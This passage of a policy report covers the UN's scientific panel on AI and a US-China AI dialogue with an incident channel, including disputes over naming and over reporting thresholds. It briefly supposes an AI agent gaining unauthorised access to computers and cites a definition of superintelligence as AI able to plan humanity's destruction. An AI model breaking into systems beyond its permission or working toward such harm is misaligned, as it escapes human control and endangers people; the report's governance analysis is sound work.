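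### The UN panel and the US-China dialogue

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and, over American objections, appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that can inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel could help countries with few AI experts understand how quickly training is becoming more efficient. But it has no treaty thresholds to review, and no organisation like the OPCW to turn its findings into proposals.

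In September 2026 the United States and China announced a direct dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and elsewhere. They could not agree on a name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both names.

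Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a government used the word for all AI, the difference would be harmless in an announcement, but it would matter in a treaty. Delegates to a treaty banning superintelligence would first have to agree on what they had banned.

The incident channel would need its own threshold. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make major companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to decide which incidents to tell each other about and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected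 the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. These thresholds are quite different, because an agent can break into many computers without seriously harming anyone.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. He noted that China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. A government in that position has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind, though it may still want to be warned about an accident.

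Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the dialogue as established and the incident channel as still being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. That would give their technical experts some practice in comparing evaluations, which they would need to do before agreeing on when to change a treaty's limits. But the dialogue has no limits to update, and the two governments have not announced that it can adopt any.
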